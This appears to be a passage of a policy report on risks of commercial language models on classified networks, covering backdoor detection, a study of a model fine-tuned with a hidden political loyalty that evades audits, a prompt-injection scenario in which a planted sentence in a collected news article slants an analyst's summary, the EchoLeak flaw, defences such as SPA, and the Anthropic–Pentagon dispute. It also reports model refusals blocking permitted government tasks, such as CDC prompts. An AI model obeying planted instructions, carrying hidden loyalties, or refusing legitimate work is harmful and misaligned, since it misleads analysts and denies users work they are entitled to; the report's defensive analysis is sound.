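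A newer scanner, described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples. It gets a model to repeat memorised text, then checks fragments of that text for signs of a trigger. Microsoft tested it on open models, both clean and with planted backdoors, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner works best on triggers that produce one fixed response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor of its own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so an agency would need the vendor's permission or cooperation.

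Questioning the model is even less reliable. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters to secretly favour one politician. When a user already held extreme views that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Auditors who tested the models with prepared prompts found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about, and even then their best technique succeeded in only 17% of attempts.

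Checking the training data worked better. Another model, given samples of the data, identified poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of it, though with more false alarms. An agency can check its own fine-tuning data this way, but only the vendor can check the original training data, which doesn't help if the agency suspects the vendor of planting the backdoor.

### The data guidance of May 2025

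NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, builds on the 2024 guidance and covers poisoning at greater length. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), includes owners of national security systems among the intended readers. The guide's ten recommended practices include recording where data came from, digitally signing datasets so that later changes can be detected, encrypting data and controlling access to it. The agencies also advise giving a model's output the same classification as its input, which agrees with the label rule for confidentiality.

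The agencies warn that nobody can "simply assume that these datasets are clean" when the data comes from the web at large. They want model developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material, and they urge caution with models that lack this certification. This goes further than the 2024 guidance. However, a vendor could sign in good faith after missing 250 poisoned documents among billions. Digital signatures have a similar limit, since they prove that a file hasn't changed since it was signed but not that its contents were trustworthy at the time.

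### How a web article could mislead an analyst

Suppose an agency collects a Persian-language news article about shipping at a port, and an attacker has added a sentence meant for language models that human readers may not notice. The agency moves the text to a library on a classified network. The transfer system checks for malware and forbidden file types, so it doesn't block the added sentence, which is ordinary prose. Weeks later an analyst asks about the port, and the search program retrieves the passage and gives it to the model with the question. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, it may omit a shipment from its summary or present the attacker's version of events as fact. An analyst who doesn't read Persian has little chance of noticing the manipulation.

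Girrens and Wang attribute the weakness to models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, natural language. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar argument in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an older attack in which a database runs text typed by a website visitor as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no such separation, so the Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed and advised designers to limit the damage it can do.

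An isolated network limits some of this damage. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could make the assistant send internal data to an outside server without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. On an air-gapped network, the data couldn't have reached the outside server. The attacker also couldn't see whether an attack had worked, or send new instructions in response to what the model did.

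Isolation doesn't prevent slanted or incomplete answers, and an agent can do more harm than a chatbot. If the agent's account has permission to write to several places, a hidden instruction could make it delete or alter files, or copy a report into the wrong compartment. The effect can also outlast the session. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves a malicious invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. Similarly, a slanted summary that an analyst saves to the library could mislead the next reader. A false account number is enough to make the invoice harmful, even without a hidden instruction, and a news article can likewise mislead a model with a false date or location.

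Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer such failures than a production model from four months earlier. This is rapid progress, but the ratio does not show how often attacks still succeed. Classified networks may also receive these improvements late, because every new version has to pass testing before analysts can use it.

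### Defences and what they cost

The 2024 guidance recommends checking and cleaning all input. A filter can remove hidden text and familiar attack phrases, but attackers can always reword their instructions. Using a second model as the filter exposes that model to the same hostile text. Shim and colleagues demonstrated a related weakness in privacy rules when an agent had to decide from the conversation whether a rule applied. They extracted between 44% and 76% of the protected items with tricks such as disguising requests for private information as ordinary collaboration.

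Moving the decision to separate software that inspects whatever the agent tries to write or share cut leaks to 3.3% or less. The agent still completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%. This design was not tested against prompt injection, but a similar check could stop a misled agent from copying files between compartments.

If each passage is labeled with its origin and reliability, the software can show the analyst which claims rest on an unknown website. This makes human review more practical, because the analyst can concentrate on those claims. Reviewers are much worse at catching omissions, because readers can't tell from a summary what it leaves out. They would have to read the original articles, often in translation, which is the work the model was supposed to save them.

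The strictest designs fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. In SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built, a planning model writes out every step from the user's request. Software checks the plan against the confidentiality and integrity rules and rejects it if untrusted data would drive a sensitive action. A second model reads the documents but cannot change the plan. The attack success rate fell to zero on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, and was 0.2% in a version with several linked requests.

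This protection made the agent much less useful. With the checks on, it completed 29% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 53% without them. For the linked requests, it completed 35.3% with the checks and 62.5% without them. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to the integrity rule, because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on information from outside. The loss could be larger in open-source intelligence, where almost all the information comes from outside.

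SPA also gives less protection to an analyst who only wants a summary. The fixed plan stops a hidden sentence from adding a step, but the model that summarises the article still reads that sentence and may slant the result. No design tested so far solves this problem. Analysts already compare reports from unrelated sources, which is probably the best check available.

On 1 May 2026 the Five Eyes cyber agencies published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would keep agents off classified networks. The Pentagon announced its agreements with eight AI companies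 for those networks also on 1 May.

### The case for using open sources anyway

An agency could avoid injection from the web by keeping web text away from its models, but it would lose a lot of intelligence. In a 2024 opinion piece, *Could AI help US intelligence end decades-long aversion to unclassified data?*, former US Army intelligence specialist Joshua Haecker argues that the agencies have long undervalued public information because they assume that secrets are better. He says that visits to Arabic-language web pages about places that Hamas later attacked rose in the days before 7 October 2023, and that a properly trained model could have given warning. This is easier to say in hindsight, and Haecker works for FiscalNote, a company that sells such information. Still, there is far more public material in foreign languages than analysts can read, and sorting through it is one of the best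 uses for a language model.

Haecker also warns that trainers who mark down answers for citing unclassified sources will teach models to ignore those sources. A strict integrity rule could have a similar effect. He prefers a single model that works across classified and unclassified networks and shows its results only on the classified side. Bell–LaPadula would allow this arrangement, but the same model would then process both planted text and secret reports. A safer compromise is to let the model use open-source text in what it produces for analysts, with the text's origin visible, and to require a person's approval before an agent acts on that text.

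## Dependence on commercial model vendors

An agency can filter its own documents and review what its agents do, but it depends on a company for the model itself and for every improved version. This dependence raises four questions: whether the vendor could deliver altered weights, whether it could access or switch off a deployed model, whether its training and contract terms can limit what the agency does with the model, and how hard it would be to switch vendors. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has produced evidence on all four, much of it in court records.

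### The dispute and the Michael memorandum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and exclude it, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

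Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He issued the formal determination on 3 March.

Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, made the security case for the label in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the memorandum's main claims. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also argued that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

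### Reaching a deployed model

The claim that Anthropic could disable Claude failed in court. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic's role ends when it hands over the model. After that, the company can't see prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The weights stay the same until a new, tested model replaces them, so the model can't drift in the way Michael described.

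Most of these details come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who has an obvious interest in the outcome. The Pentagon's change of position is better evidence. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, filed a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The Pentagon and its contractors control the networks where Claude ran, so they were in a good position to contradict Ramasamy if he was wrong.

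Lin's finding applies to a vendor that did not host its own model. Whoever runs the servers can presumably turn them off. Some of the eight companies that signed agreements in May, such as Google, both make models and sell cloud services. For each deployment, an agency would need to establish who has administrative access.

### Altered weights

Once remote control was no longer at issue in the case, the government argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. This is technically plausible, since the backdoor experiments described earlier show that a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when it encounters a trigger, and a vendor is better placed than any outsider to plant a backdoor. Anthropic won the point in court because the government offered no evidence against the company's claim that existing tests would catch such a change, but the research gives good reason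 to doubt that claim.

The Pentagon has one strong protection because it decides when to install a new model. If it distrusts an update, it can keep the old version while it investigates, though this means falling behind. This control does not help if the installed version is already compromised. Michael told the court that the department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and Lin noted that the government did not claim to have found any.

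Every vendor poses this risk. The government conceded that Claude was no more dangerous than any other "black box" model, which left trust as the only factor specific to Anthropic. The evidence that the company would sabotage its own product is thin. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and on 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic hostile, Michael emailed him that "we are very close here" on a new contract. But even if a company's leaders have good intentions, a foreign agent on the staff could tamper with its model weights without their knowledge, and this could happen at any of the eight companies.

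### Refusals and contract terms

A vendor with no access to a deployed model can still limit its use, because refusals learned in training are part of the weights. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written constitution of broader principles. A model trained this way might refuse a lawful request on an air-gapped network without anyone at the company knowing.

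In 2025 Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit says that built-in restrictions stopped tasks for government users more than once. Lin discusses only the CDC case, and found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

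Refusals are easier to detect than backdoors because they occur in response to ordinary requests, so testers can count them. But testers can't anticipate everything an analyst will ask in a crisis. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

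Contract terms work differently. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, so the two remaining bans would probably have affected few analysts who read foreign reporting. Lin found that the policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Michael's concern was that the company might still interfere, and he cited two incidents:

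- **The exception procedure.** Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban. His memorandum described this as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself.
- **The question about an operation.** An unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the legality or morality of its use. Anthropic did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the label was imposed that the company had no objection.

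Neither incident shows interference, but a commander could reasonably object to having to phone a company during an operation. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government.

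Amodei defended the bans partly on grounds of reliability. He said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. If he is right, deleting the clauses would let the Pentagon use the model for these tasks but would not make it more reliable.

### Two rulings under two statutes

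Hegseth applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The definitions of "supply chain risk" in the two laws are similar but not identical:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
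| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that § 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She also found serious procedural faults, since the Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary but Michael had written this one, and the record contained no discussion of less drastic measures. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin also held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it due process. She left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

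Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao in the D.C. Circuit, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude's continued use. He cited the built-in restrictions and the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

The D.C. Circuit majority decided that § 4713 requires no hostile motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that "manipulate" can mean to operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow something. On that reading, a vendor that trains its model to refuse certain tasks does both, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, opposes the ruling and had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

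Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as directed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* mistakenly says that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition. As Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) notes, she concluded that the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim.

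The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement, since Anthropic could be "any person" without being "an adversary", but it can't explain the conflict over free speech. Lin thought the officials' words showed a wish to make an example of a critic. Katsas relied on the timing. Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he rejected the contract term.

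The majority's concern about reliability is valid, because a tool that may refuse a task is a problem for its user whatever the maker's motives. However, the other leading vendors also train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading gives the Pentagon wide discretion to exclude a vendor but does little to help it identify which vendors are dangerous.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in the petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The request was still pending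 on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

### The cost of leaving

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September, and the removal went ahead during the legal dispute. Judge Lin suspended the § 3252 designation on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it on 3 June, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

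On 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved, which means the Pentagon missed the original deadline, although the work on Maven had moved months earlier. His end-of-September date for the rest was only a forecast. Michael did not explain what the 90% measured. If it counted users or queries, the remaining 10% could include the systems hardest to change.

Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep providing its services to the Pentagon for up to six months during the transition. The government was therefore relying on a supplier it had just called a threat to national security, even though conditions for replacing Claude were favourable. Anthropic couldn't switch the model off, Amodei had offered to help, and competing models were available. Six months is fairly quick for replacing software on classified networks.

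Michael says the change has "been great". Vincent quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael led the break with Anthropic, so his account is not independent evidence. He conceded that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. Leaving a vendor can also mean losing access to its future models. The government has remained interested in Anthropic's newer technology, and Lin describes talks between Amodei and the White House in April about the Mythos model.

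### Alternatives to a single vendor

An agency can reduce its dependence in several ways, but none of them answers all four questions:

| Remedy | Altered weights | Access after deployment | Limits on use | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several vendors | Little help, and more models to check | Limits the damage if one vendor withdraws | Lets the agency switch to a model with fewer limits | Much lower if replacements have passed testing |
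| Government-held weights | No help | Ends it, if the government also runs the servers | Refusals remain, and contract terms may too | Lower, since the old model can keep running |
| Open-weight models | More people can inspect them, but backdoors may remain | Ends it on the agency's own servers | Further training can remove refusals; licence terms vary | Low |
| Government-built models | Removes the vendor but not poisoned public data | Ends it | The government sets them | No vendor to leave, but a very high initial cost |

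The Pentagon has chosen several vendors. This is the best way to make it easier to leave any one of them, provided that staff keep a second model tested and ready and don't build their software around the first. Analysts can also use the second model to check a refusal or a strange answer. It is less useful against poisoned training data, because vendors collect text from the same public web and may pick up the same planted pages.

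More vendors may not mean more choice over terms. In January Hegseth ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause, and he told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The clause removes a source of uncertainty for commanders, but it also removes an outside check on how the military uses the models. After OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", according to a leaked memorandum that Lin's order describes. Amodei was criticising a rival, but some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

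An article in Foreign Policy In Focus argues that the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI is creating a security weakness. One official who uses GenAI.mil told Vincent that the department should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". The complaint about GenAI.mil was that restrictions made its tools much less productive than commercial ones.

Government-held weights would change less than it might seem, because a vendor in Anthropic's position already cannot access the deployed copy. An agency would mainly gain a lasting legal right to run and fine-tune that copy after a dispute with the vendor. It would also have to guard the weights, and the copy would gradually fall behind newer models.

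Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, reduce dependence on vendors further. The Army's TRACLM shows that a small team can adapt one to military work. But attackers can also download an identical copy and practise prompt injection on it before they plant text for the agency to collect. A model built entirely by the government would avoid that problem if its weights stayed secret, but Captain Lugo's 2024 objection to the expense still applies to frontier models. The government would also need to train it on public text, which could be poisoned too.
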